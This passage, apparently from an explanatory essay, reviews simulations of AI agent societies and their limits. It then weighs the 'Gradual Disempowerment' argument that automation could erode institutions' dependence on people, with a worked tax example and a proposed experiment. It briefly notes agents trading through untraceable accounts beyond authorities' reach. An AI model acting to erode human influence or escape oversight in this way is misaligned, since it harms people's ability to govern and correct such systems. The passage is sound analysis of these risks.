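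A government that tested a stimulus payment in this town would conclude that the payment had no effect. Businesses could set prices and pay wages, so a lack of tools does not fully explain the result, although the menus may have encouraged agents to leave prices alone. Regmi and colleagues did not test whether simply reminding owners that they can raise wages would have changed the result.

The length of a run can also change the conclusion. The rank correlation between agents' starting and final wealth was 0.964 after two weeks, 0.832 after 12 and 0.752 after 26. A researcher who stopped at two weeks could conclude that the rich stay rich and recommend a wealth tax, even though the link was slowly weakening without one. Only four runs lasted 12 weeks and only one lasted 26, so the long-term trend needs more evidence. Replacing the Qwen model with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome tested,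 while removing the agents' memory had no detectable economic effect.

Most agent societies are also much smaller than economies with legal systems. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid society needs individual objectives, rules and governance, autonomy, and a large population with lasting interactions, and finds that existing systems have only some of these. Simulations with two firms or five fishers lack a large population, and a sandbox without institutions lacks rules and governance. Large populations can behave in new ways, for example when agents flood a communication channel that worked well for a small group.

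Small experiments are still useful. A two-player game can show whether a contract changes an incentive, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that causes become harder to identify as a simulation grows more complex. But estimating how much a law would help an economy requires evidence at a larger scale, from more than one model and over a longer period.

### Will the legal system stay the same?

One response to alarming sandbox results is that existing law supplies the institutions the sandbox lacks. An AI agent that fishes, trades or signs contracts does so for a person or company. That owner already needs a fishing licence, has to honour contracts and can be liable for damage. Courts and regulators can also change the rules when agents find a loophole. On this view, a simulated society's collapse without institutions shows why we have laws, but is weak evidence about economies that enforce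 them.

The argument is strongest where authorities can identify an agent's owner and observe what the agent does, as with a licensed boat landing its catch at a port. It is weaker for agents that trade across borders through untraceable accounts. Lee and colleagues describe a network of agents on the open internet that negotiate without shared rules or a way to resolve disputes. Sandbox results could apply fairly directly to such a network, even though every country it operates in has laws.

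A deeper objection is that the legal system may itself change. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over this work, institutions may have less reason to respond to people, even if people keep their formal rights. Those who gain economic power could use it to win political changes that give them more. This could happen without an AI seizing control, because each replacement of a person by a machine may look sensible on its own.

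A government's dependence on workers for revenue can protect their rights. Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax and spends 20 of them protecting workers' rights. If workers provide 60 units of the tax, a general strike could cost the government more than the protection does. If automated firms provide 90 units, workers can withhold only 10, which is less than the protection costs, so a government that cared only about revenue would stop protecting them. Voters might still remove that government, so the outcome depends on whether elections still decide who governs.

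People could keep their influence in other ways, for example by owning the automated firms or writing stronger protections into law while they still have bargaining power. AI could also strengthen enforcement by making detection cheaper, which in the model by Coelho and colleagues makes it worthwhile to protect more fish. But cheaper detection serves the public only if the people who control it want it to, an assumption Kulveit and colleagues question.

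The experiments provide little evidence on this dispute because almost none of them change how much an institution depends on people. The contracts in *CoopEval* are always enforced faithfully, and the king in SovSim has the same powers every month. Rehm's agents can rewrite their laws, but all the voters are AI agents, so the experiment cannot show what happens to human voters. The catch-share study covers a period ending in 2003, long before AI could replace officials or fishers.

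The biased courts in *Law in Silico* suggest how a company might use a captured legal system against its workers, which is one step of the argument, but they don't show that automation would lead to such capture. The town without laws is more revealing, because workers there won concessions by striking, which worked only because the company needed their labour. A direct test would let the company gradually replace the workers with machines, and make the government's income depend on taxes from both. If the legislature stopped closing loopholes as the workers' share of taxes fell, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' argument, at least for simulated legislators.
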